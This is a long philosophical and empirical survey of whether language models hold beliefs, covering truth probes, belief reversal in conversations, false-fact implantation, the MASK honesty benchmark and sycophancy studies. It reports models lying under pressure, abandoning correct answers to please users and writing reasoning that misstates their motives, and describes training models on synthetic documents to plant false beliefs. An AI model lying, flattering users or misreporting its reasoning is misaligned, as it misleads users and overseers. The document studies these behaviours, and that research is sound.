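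Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to do without labels saying which statements are true. They looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, since one should be true and the other false. This method lets researchers use statements whose truth nobody knows, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. But other properties follow the same pattern. If most Westerners believe a statement, they usually don't believe its negation, so the method could instead find a direction for what most Westerners believe. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also unreliable when they reworded sentences with negations.

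Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found truth directions by taking the difference between averages, as in the example with two numbers, and looked at negated statements separately. The direction for statements about where cities are could differ from the direction for statements about where they are not. One explanation they considered was that models track the truth of several kinds of statement without having a single representation of truth.

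### Four standards for calling a state a belief

After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding how far an internal state resembles a belief:

- **Accuracy:** what researchers read from the state is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the state gives consistent results for a statement, its negation, its rewordings and its combinations with other statements.
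- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state when it works out what to write.

In a thought experiment about use, researchers ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. They then alter the model's internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as less true. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

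In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested Marks and Tegmark's probe on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using some 23,000 statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. Its accuracy was moderate when it read only the last token, and fell sharply when it had to read every token in a sentence. The differing directions for negated statements count against its coherence. Its uniformity was also poor, because a probe trained on one of the three topics did much worse on the others.

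To test whether a model uses the truth direction a probe finds, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut off sentences just before the word that makes them true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". They shifted the model's internal state along that direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the right word than the probability of a random word. On their standardised scale, the effect was 0.155 for Marks and Tegmark's probe and 0.439 for their own new probe. Marks and Tegmark's probe therefore seems to detect something connected with truth in some kinds of sentence, and this has a modest effect on what the models write.

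Herrmann and Levinstein say that a state can meet each standard to different degrees, and that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to call it belief-like. This fits the region view well. But they adopted the uniformity standard partly for researchers' convenience, and they accept that a model might track truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense. So when a probe trained on statements about cities fails on statements about medicines, that is better evidence against a single readable mark of truth than against the model having beliefs.

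### Statements about places that don't exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also criticise probes that sort every statement into true or false. Nadia, who didn't know whether Tom was at home, neither believed nor disbelieved that he was. A probe with only two answers can't represent a state like hers. To test probes on statements a model has no information about, the researchers invented names and wrote sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Even after they added a procedure that let the probes answer "neither", the probes often classified these statements confidently as true or false.

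Their own probe combines three detectors, one each for statements that are true, false or neither for the model. It can use any token in the sentence, because the truth may become clear before the full stop. It gives a set of possible answers meant to include the right one at least, say, nine times out of ten. The answer is confident if the set contains only "true" and uncertain if it also contains "neither". This probe did better than the two-answer probes on the topic it was trained on and transferred better to the other topics.

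The directions for truth and falsehood were nearly independent rather than opposite. They averaged 1.93 on a measure that is 1 when two directions lie on the same line and 2 when they are fully independent, so moving a statement away from "true" doesn't necessarily move it towards "false". Another probe, developed by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, scored 0.411 for its influence on the models' output, almost as high as the new probe, but it transferred poorly to new topics. A direction can thus affect what a model writes without being a general marker of truth.

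The signal for "neither" may come from unfamiliar words such as "Staakess" and "Marbate" rather than from the lack of an opinion. Real but obscure towns would make a better test, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that researchers should check their invented examples against more natural ones. They also warn that human labels may not match what a model has learnt. If a model had wrongly learnt that Bissau is in Congo, a probe that classified that statement as true would be reading the model correctly but would be marked wrong. Their own probe also learns from human labels, so it doesn't fully avoid this problem.

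Even if the signal is real, it isn't evidence of in-between belief. A model with no information about Staakess clearly doesn't believe that it is in Marbate, and neither does a person who has never heard of the place. A list could represent this by leaving out both the statement and its negation. In an in-between case, the model would have to treat a statement as true in some circumstances and not in others.

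### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

Such changes occur within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They wrote yes-or-no questions, gave the model each question with both answers, and recorded its internal activity as it processed "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a direction in that activity that separated right answers from wrong ones. For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's score along this direction from the right answer's. The difference is positive when the right answer scores higher and negative when the wrong one does.

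The researchers began with a game of "opposite day", in which the model was supposed to give wrong answers. During the game the direction reversed, so that wrong answers scored higher than right ones. It may have been marking the answer that the situation called for, which is usually the true one. They therefore fitted a new direction on examples from both ordinary conversations and the game, so that it had to pick out true answers in both.

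Even this improved direction reversed in longer conversations. In one, an AI system discussed whether it was conscious, and in another it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Other systems or people had produced both conversations, and the researchers presented them to Gemma as though it had taken part. Afterwards, the direction still mostly separated right answers from wrong ones for basic science, but it reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation. The percentages of questions that the model answered correctly changed in a similar way:

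| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakra results are more informative, because people disagree about some of the right answers concerning AI consciousness. But the researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, and the direction reversed in much the same way, which showed that the reversal was not due only to using other systems' words. The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in the 4-billion-parameter version, so it may not disappear as models get larger. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Burns's method. After a long conversation, it usually did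 worse than chance on the conversation's topic and sometimes failed on basic facts.

Lampinen and colleagues think that the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had hardly any effect, presumably because it was plainly fiction and gave the model no part to play. On this reading, the probe had picked out something like "true according to the character who is speaking", which matches the truth in the short, ordinary exchanges researchers usually train probes on.

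The model could also be compared to Price's churchgoer, who accepts something on Sundays and sets it aside during the week, but isn't acting. The steady results for basic science show that only part of what the model represents changed, which fits both an actor and a half-believer. It would help to know whether the model relies on its new claims about chakras when it does something else in the same conversation, such as giving medical advice. The probe can't show this, because the researchers supplied the answers before measuring the model's activity, so they couldn't tell whether the model would have used that activity to choose an answer. They also tested only a few conversations.

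### What a mark of truth could be reading

A future probe that met all four standards and stayed reliable in long conversations would show that a model marks a sentence as true when it processes it. This is more like a judgement than a standing belief, because the model need not have stored the sentence. A pocket calculator can confirm that 7 × 8 is 56 without having stored the answer.

Such a mark would suit the list view in one respect. Fodor's followers need something that distinguishes a belief from other stored sentences, such as a line from a play, and a single direction shared by all accepted sentences could help do the job of the belief box. But the map view can also explain the mark. A model could mark "Paris is north of Madrid" as true because it had stored that sentence, or because it had worked out the answer from an internal map of Europe. To tell these apart, researchers have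 to change one fact inside a model and see which others change with it, as experiments with implanted facts try to do.

A network trained on the board game Othello is a better example of something map-like. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) used probes to read which pieces were on which squares from the network's activity. They then altered the activity so that a black piece on a square became white, and the network's next moves suited the altered board. The network therefore seems to contain a model of the board and use it to choose moves. But it might store a separate entry for each of the 64 squares, and even a clear case of an inner map can look like a list when researchers read it one square at a time.

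Probe scores also vary smoothly, but this is weak evidence for the region view. A score measures how far a statement lies from the probe's boundary, so, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, a middling score could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe separates the cases poorly. Even scores that measured the model's confidence perfectly would be compatible with a list that gives a credence for each proposition. The reversals in conversation are better evidence for the region view because they separate things that usually go together in a believer. A model can still represent the truth about sound and space correctly while its representation of claims about chakras as true or false depends on the role it seems to be playing.

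### Keeping a log of a system's attitudes

Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and goals, a project he calls propositional interpretability. Finding which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers who know the whole proposition still need to know whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

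His long-term aim is "thought logging", a record of a system's most important attitudes over time. During a game of chess, the log might show that the system has the goal of winning, has a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then forms the goal of making that move. Current methods are a long way from this. Researchers usually have to train a probe on one proposition at a time, using examples they have already labelled, so it can't reveal a thought that nobody expected. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress with probes that find names and countries separately and then work out which belong together, for example that Greg lives in Italy. These probes still work only for a few kinds of statement, and it isn't clear how to extend the approach to goals.

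Some AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer. Chalmers thinks this text may help as a log of their reasoning, but he cites evidence that it can misstate why a model gave its answer. It may also leave out important steps.

Chalmers says that the project doesn't need a language of thought, though it may seem to assume the list view because a log is a list. He counts the map-like states of a mouse finding its way among the attitudes that a log could describe. He also sees that the log can't be complete, because anyone who believes a proposition arguably also believes that either it or some other proposition is true, and there are endless other propositions. He suggests recording only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes, or letting researchers search for the ones they want.

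Nadia's beliefs show how a log could describe a map. She had 64 beliefs about the weather, the heating and Tom, but the entries "it is raining" and "the heating is on" would be enough to determine them all. Another log could replace the second entry with "the heating is on if and only if it is raining" and leave open the same two possibilities. Both logs would be correct, and the entries in either one need not match separate items in her mind. A log could also cover a model whose answers depend on the conversation, because Chalmers suggests treating such cases as Schwitzgebel treats in-between believing. The entry would then have to include the circumstances in which the model treats the claim as true.

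Chalmers would also like a log to record the system's reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and to identify the internal mechanisms responsible. This raises the question about Clouseau again. If the log correctly records that he suspected the butler because of the hotel and not the train, then his belief about the hotel must have helped cause the suspicion while his belief about the train did not. A system that stores sentences separately could easily meet that condition. In a network like the one that learnt about dogs and fish, researchers might establish only that different training would have led to a different answer.

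## How language models behave when their beliefs are tested

Researchers can also test a language model's beliefs through its behavior, by asking it questions and giving it tasks. If a model says that cakes should bake at 350°F, that one answer is weak evidence of belief, because the wording of the question may have suggested the figure. A model that believes the claim should give the same answer when researchers reword the question or ask it in Korean. It should rely on the claim in other reasoning, such as estimating how fast a bakery's ovens wear out. It should keep its answer when a user insists that it is wrong without giving a reason. If asked to program a smart oven to bake a cake, it should set the temperature to 350°F.

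Schwitzgebel would count all of these as dispositions in the stereotype for the belief, though none of the tests measures felt assent. A model can have each disposition to a greater or lesser degree. For example, it may keep its answer under nine rewordings out of ten, use the claim in most calculations but not all, and give way to some users. Resistance is the hardest to score, since a believer should resist mere insistence but yield to good evidence. Helton would not call a state a belief if no evidence could change it.

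### Consistency and editing in 2021

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) ran early versions of these tests on models with about 100 million parameters, tiny by later standards. They asked, for example, which team Ali Kanaan plays for, and then which team he is associated with. Across many such pairs, the models gave the same answer to both wordings 69.5 per cent of the time. On a second set of questions, about people's awards, education and so on, they did so only 25.8 per cent of the time. In the first set, answers agreed 92 per cent of the time when the original answer was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong, which suggests many of the wrong answers were guesses rather than false beliefs.

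The researchers also tested whether models follow simple logic, such as the rule that if a viper is a vertebrate, it has a brain. When models got the first claim right, they also got the second right 85.6 per cent of the time. But when a model denied that an animal had a brain, it denied that the animal was a vertebrate only 16.5 per cent of the time, although the two inferences are logically equivalent.

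These results need not contradict each other, because both rates can come from the same mistakes. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 animals as vertebrates, and 77 of those 90 as having brains. It has followed the rule that vertebrates have brains in 86 per cent of cases and made 13 mistakes. If it also classifies three of the ten non-vertebrates as having no brain, it has classified 16 animals as brainless. Only three of those 16 answers, or 19 per cent, fit the rule. A single score for "logical consistency" can therefore make the same model look fairly consistent or very inconsistent, depending on which rate is used.

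Hase and colleagues then changed single answers by adjusting the models' weights. On the questions about people, ordinary further training succeeded 98 per cent of the time, but it changed other answers too. The models kept only 41 per cent of their answers to a second, logically unrelated question about the same person. For example, an edit to the awards Mary Good had won could change a model's answer about where she had studied. A method the researchers designed to limit such damage raised the share of answers kept to 48 per cent, but it fell to 7 per cent after ten edits in a row.

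The researchers also took 10,444 claims, reversed a model's verdict on each in turn, and recorded which other verdicts changed. Each edit changed about 180 other verdicts on average, for a total of 1.88 million changes, and the researchers could see no reason why one claim affected another. These models fitted neither the list view, on which an edit to one belief should leave unrelated beliefs alone, nor the map view, on which an edit may change many other beliefs, but only those whose content is connected with it.

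The edits may have been partly to blame, since a clumsy change to the weights could do damage that reveals little about how a model normally stores facts. Weakly held answers also changed most often. On the questions about teams, about 4 per cent of right answers changed after an edit, compared with 25 per cent of wrong ones. The researchers concluded that the models had the qualities of believers only to a limited extent, but still described them as having beliefs because those qualities come in degrees.

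### Implanting a false fact

Dennett doubted that a surgeon could make Tom believe he has a brother in Cleveland by writing one sentence in his brain, because a belief needs others that fit with it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried something similar on a language model, but supplied the other beliefs as well. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, they implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.

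The researchers compared three ways of getting the model to believe the story. The simplest was a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Another AI model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second method, mechanistic editing, rewrites the link between a subject and an object inside the network, so that "the capital of France" leads to Rome instead of Paris. To insert a whole story this way, the researchers split it into single sentences. For the third method, synthetic document finetuning, an AI model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the false fact were true. The researchers then trained Llama on these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

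To measure how deeply the model believed a fact, they tested how widely it used the fact, how well the fact survived challenge, and whether the model represented it internally like things it had learnt normally. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked the model to write code for an oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both usually made the model reason and act as though false facts were true, except for the most absurd ones. Mechanistic editing mostly failed, often changing one detail or consequence of a fact without changing the rest.

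This failure seems to count against the list view, because the editors inserted the story as a list of sentences and the model did not put them together. But the failure may have come from the editing method rather than from anything about belief, since the method works best on short sentences with simple subjects and many of the inserted sentences were long.

The other two methods, document training and prompting, gave different results when the model was challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just learnt something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued with it over four turns. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters had passed an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, which they had actually rejected. After document training, the model still said that the amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48. The model that had only received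 a prompt dropped the claim and correctly said that the amendment had failed, so it had evidently retained the true information.

How well document training worked depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | When challenged | Could a specially trained probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly survived | No |
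| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly survived | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The last column comes from a stricter truth probe. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted facts as true, even those the model had only received in a prompt. So Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a new probe to tell them apart. The new probe succeeded with the less plausible facts, but that doesn't prove the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

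The gravity example is a good case of in-between belief. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the model had stored both this law and the correct inverse square law, and that the task determined which one it retrieved. That would explain the result, but to predict what the model would do next, we would still have to learn which tasks bring out which law.

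In another comparison, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of one story instead of 40,000 varied documents. It did about equally well on direct questions but much worse on the bakery budget and similar tests, so direct questions alone don't show how far a belief has spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes an even larger gap. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed what models said when asked directly about these subjects, but not how they carried out related tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect such tasks. The two studies' results may differ partly because these synthetic documents covered contested issues, while the earlier ones covered a practical matter, the oven temperature for a cake.

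More reasoning did not help the models detect the falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In the cake example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

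Evidence was more effective. When a simulated web search returned the true story, the trained models often gave up the false one, which Helton would welcome in a believer. But the original model, without that training, accepted the false story about as readily when the search returned it instead. Both seem to have relied too readily on the search results.

### How MASK decides what a model believes

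Researchers need to know what a model believes before they can judge whether it is lying. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. They avoided situations that offered new evidence, since that might change the model's beliefs. In a separate conversation, they asked about the same fact neutrally. If the model's statement under pressure contradicted its neutral answer, they counted it as a lie.

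The models of early 2025 often lied by this standard. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. When the researchers repeated each situation ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once in 63 per cent of the situations. Most of these models answered the neutral questions accurately, so ignorance can't explain the false statements.

A model's answers to the neutral question may conflict. The researchers asked it three times, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions. If the answers conflicted, or the model didn't seem to know, they recorded the model as having no belief, so none of its later statements could count as a lie. This rule treats belief as all or nothing, and the number of questions affects the result. Suppose a model answers yes to each question nine times out of ten, independently of its other answers. Its answers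 will all match 73 per cent of the time with three questions and 59 per cent of the time with five. A model that answered yes or no at random would pass the three-question test one time in four and the five-question test one time in 16.

The rule can also make a model look honest because it has so few beliefs. A version of Llama with only a billion parameters had the lowest rate of lying in the study, 13.1 per cent, but it was honest in just 13.9 per cent of cases, slightly fewer than Grok 2. In the remaining 73 per cent it evaded the question or had no belief by this rule. Ren and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated their analysis without the cases in which a model had no belief. Larger models still tended to lie more, but the link was weaker, and it disappeared with the ten-run version of the score.

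A graded score would avoid the cut-off. It could record that a model answers yes to 90 per cent of neutral questions about a claim and 20 per cent of those asked under pressure, and researchers would not first have to decide whether the model believes the claim. The drawback is that lying seems to require contradicting a definite belief. If a model answers yes to only 60 per cent of neutral questions, it would be odd to call a later "no" a lie, and calling it 60 per cent of a lie would not be much clearer.

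MASK also defines belief by what a model says in one setting. All its neutral questions come with the same short instruction to be a helpful assistant, and whatever the model says consistently in that setting counts as its belief. Psychologists who questioned Price's churchgoer only on Wednesdays might take him for a consistent sceptic. If they questioned him only on Sundays, they would find a consistent believer and would have to describe his weekday conduct as pretence or weakness.

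Ren and colleagues have some evidence that the neutral setting is the right one. After GPT-4o had made its statements under pressure, they asked it, outside that situation, whether it had told the truth. Its answers agreed with their verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time. This supports their choice of setting because the model disowned statements that were still in its context. But asking outside the situation creates another neutral setting, so the two methods would probably agree even if the model's answers simply varied with the setting.

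Consistency seems to increase with ability. Larger models passed MASK's consistency checks more often. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that inferred beliefs generally predict behavior better in more capable models. Dennett's account of real patterns would lead us to look for this predictive pattern, but the pattern leaves open whether a belief is a stored item.

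### Answers that give way to a user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, even when that person is wrong. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their answers 4 to 11 per cent of the time when asked only "Are you sure?", with no new information. When users firmly asserted something false, the rate rose to between 15 and 34 per cent. The models gave up correct answers for wrong ones in 13 to 27.5 per cent of cases.

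Some of these changes could be reasonable, because even a bare question can be evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose people ask "Are you sure?" after 60 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones. A model that was 90 per cent confident should lower its confidence to 75 per cent (0.18 ÷ 0.24) and keep its answer. A model that was only 60 per cent confident should drop to 33 per cent (0.12 ÷ 0.36) and change its mind. So models that mostly abandon the answers they were least confident in may just be treating the user as a source of information, but this would not explain why a model abandoned confident answers just as often.

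The effect of different kinds of pressure also counts against it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, a flat statement of the wrong answer swayed the written reasoning more than an appeal to authority or to what other people think. After flat statements, the reasoning went along with the wrong answer in 31 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the most resistant model, and in 79 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. Somebody weighing testimony would normally trust an expert more than an unexplained assertion. The models may have found appeals to authority suspicious, but it seems more likely that they were following the user than assessing the evidence.

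*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) objects that most such studies treat every departure from a model's first answer as giving in. Psychologists who study persuasion in people measure more than this, such as how far a proposed view can be from a person's own before she stops moving towards it. A model that moved a little towards nearby views and ignored distant ones would behave quite differently from one that agreed with everybody, though both might change their answers equally often.

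These studies also need a first answer that nobody has influenced. Researchers can easily get one for a mathematics problem, but *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) points out that there may not be one when a user begins by describing her own experiences or opinions. The model's first reply already responds to what she said, so researchers have no neutral answer to compare it with.

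Having a long conversation or reading a long text can change a model's answers even if nobody is trying to persuade it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) separates these cases from deliberate persuasion, and counts a belief as having shifted if either the model's stated view or its choice of action changes. Checking actions is better than only asking questions, but a model playing a character could change both its stated views and its actions without changing its beliefs.

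### Changed belief, pretence or no belief

When a model's answer shifts, it may have changed its mind, it may be pretending, or it may have had no belief to begin with. Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Explanation | Neutral questions before the shift | Other tasks in the same conversation | When a wrong answer would do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Consistent answers | Uses the new claim | Keeps the new claim |
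| Pretence | Consistent answers | Uses the new claim where the part requires it | Returns to the old one |
| No belief | Answers already vary | No stable pattern | No stable pattern |

Slocum and colleagues ran something close to the test in the last column. They told one model to pretend that a false fact was true, and it did so convincingly when they asked ordinary questions. They then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause harm. For subtle errors and false past events, it gave the false answer much less often than a model trained on the synthetic documents. Price's boy similarly shows what he really believes if he calls his sister back from the bear. The trained model kept to the falsehood despite the likely harm, as a person with a sincere false belief would.

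Their training experiments show the same distinction. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model still came to believe all but the most obvious falsehoods, although it could identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked. They then trained it on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model didn't believe the false facts. The researchers suggest that it had learnt the falsehoods as part of a role, which did not affect its ordinary answers.

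Sycophancy is harder to classify. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7 per cent of the time on average. That work traced the agreement to the later layers of the network, where the models overrode facts they had learnt. If so, a model that agrees with a user's mistake still has the right answer in its earlier layers, which looks more like going along with somebody than being convinced. But if the model then uses the wrong answer to write the user's code or plan her journey, by Schwitzgebel's standard it is at least part of the way to believing that answer.

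A natural way to test whether a person has changed their mind is to ask again the next day. This doesn't work on a language model whose weights stay fixed, because a new conversation begins without the earlier one. The model would return to its original answer whether it had been persuaded or was only pretending to agree. Researchers have to test for a changed belief before the conversation ends, ideally with a task whose outcome doesn't matter to the user who pressured the model.

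## Ascribing beliefs to artificial agents

Behavioural tests can show how steadily a model relies on a claim, but researchers still have to decide whether to call what they find a belief. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a way to decide this for any machine, with a thermostat as one of his first examples.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

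Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on at 19 and off at 21, and does nothing in between. McCarthy ascribes to it one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He ascribes to it no belief about who won the Battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heating is on. Nor does he ascribe to it any understanding of coldness. The person describing the thermostat supplies the words "too cold", and no part of the thermostat has to correspond to them.

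McCarthy's rule has the form *B*(*s*, *p*), which is true when a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. For a thermostat, the rule matches a reading of 18 degrees with "the room is too cold". We could write many rules for a complicated machine, so McCarthy also proposed standards for judging a set of ascribed beliefs. The set should include the obvious consequences of the beliefs in it, change sensibly when new information arrives, and be as consistent as possible. It should make the machine's behaviour look like a reasonable way of pursuing its goals. It should also include what the machine asserts, unless we ascribe to the machine a goal that involves lying. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well, we should prefer the smaller one, so we ascribe no beliefs to a stone.

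McCarthy called an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but barely useful, because we understand thermostats without it. He admitted he was partly being provocative. He thought ascription was most useful for things we only partly understand. Even an engineer with the whole program may need it, because a simulation could be a billion times too slow, or because she can find a fault faster by asking which of the machine's beliefs is false.

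When his house became too hot upstairs, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which prevented a controller from turning off the hot water. A plumber who blamed a false belief might have replaced a working thermostat.

The rule produces a list of sentences, but McCarthy did not assume that the machine stores any of them. Whoever describes the machine chooses them for convenience, much as Crane treats propositions as models. If several sets of ascriptions are reasonably good, the machine believes only the sentences that all of them include. If we applied this to Sam, the art critic, he would believe neither "my son is a great artist" nor "my son is not a great artist", because one good description of him includes the first and another includes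 the second.

McCarthy expected such conflicts to be rare. He compared the task to breaking a code, where two quite different solutions almost never fit the same message unless it is very short. If good descriptions often conflicted, he argued, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we say about our acquaintances. Crane could answer that Sam is such a case. Language models produce a lot of text to interpret, which ought to help. But a codebreaker can assume that the whole message uses one cipher, and we can't safely assume anything similar about a model that gives different answers in different conversations.

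### Whether a believer needs more than the right behaviour

A quick argument that language models have beliefs is that they can tell us the capital of France, so they know it, and whoever knows something believes it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a model's knowing something from our coming to know it by using the model. People also learn capitals from atlases, which have no beliefs. The paper adds that a false belief is defective, so a state with some other standard of success might represent the world without being a belief. For example, a state that correctly predicts the next word of a fairy tale succeeds even if the sentence is false.

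Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider models that invent new names for things. No human author has given such a name a meaning for the model to pass on, whereas an atlas passes on only what its makers meant. They argue that, on interpretationism, inventing such names is direct evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and that anyone who finds interpretationism even somewhat plausible should therefore become more confident that they do.

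Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), require a believer to have internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think language models have such representations. As evidence, they cite a network that learnt Othello. Its training left out every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, yet it played those games as well as the others, so it can't just have memorised games.

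Goldstein and Levinstein leave the second question open. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, break a task into parts, test their work and change their plans when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to explain this by saying that the agent has beliefs about the code and wants to do what the user asked. One doubt is that the user supplies the goal, but this seems weak, because an employee also gets her tasks from somebody else and still needs beliefs to carry them out. Another is that each session usually starts without memories of earlier ones. A more serious doubt is that small changes in the instructions can greatly change the agent's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein call such instability potentially the greatest threat to the idea that models have beliefs.

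Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, drops the requirement of internal representations. Superficialism is the view that whether someone believes something depends only on facts near the surface, which for him include what she would do, think and consciously feel, but not how her brain or program produces it. He asks us to imagine that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan behaves and feels exactly as she does but has a different inner architecture, so that he only "schmelieves" it. He argues that we would soon want a word for what they have in common, and that it would be more useful than "believes" or "schmelieves", because we care about such things as whether they would be horrified to get plaid dungarees for their birthdays.

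Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience among the dispositions that make up belief, so a machine without any could be at best an in-between believer. He doubts that people will soon agree on whether AI systems are conscious, so he introduces "belief*", which has the same pattern of dispositions without the conscious ones. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it passes much the same behavioural tests as one that believes cakes should bake at 350°F. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first said iron, then counted along the row and changed its answer to cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. He thought such models probably had beliefs* about Paris but none about waffles. He saw no sharp line between the two cases, and suggested that an ascription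 need only be good enough for the purpose at hand.

The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko calls himself an anti-realist about belief. As Schwitzgebel describes his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Posłajko thinks people ordinarily take beliefs to be stored inner states that cause what we do. If there are no such states, the ordinary concept is misleading and needs revision, but it can still be true and useful to say that someone believes something. Schwitzgebel thinks ordinary usage is less consistent, and that people sometimes treat beliefs as surface patterns. He also expects an anti-realist to accept talk of robots' beliefs if it proves useful, though Posłajko mentions artificial systems only in passing.

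In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets aside the question of whether models really believe anything and introduces the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the interpretation that it has the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief. Engineers can then ask whether a coding agent quasi-believes that it is writing for Linux without first settling what belief is. The answer helps them predict which commands the agent will use.

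Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about its user, yet the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. McCarthy's standards help here, because we can predict ELIZA's replies better from its few rules than by ascribing a desire to it. Congdon also thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, and that the term "quasi-belief" only postpones the decision.

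### Role play, and who is playing

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) ties the idea of belief to behaviour. Strictly speaking, a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. It does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He thinks that as these systems become more sophisticated, it becomes more appropriate to speak of belief, and with fewer caveats.

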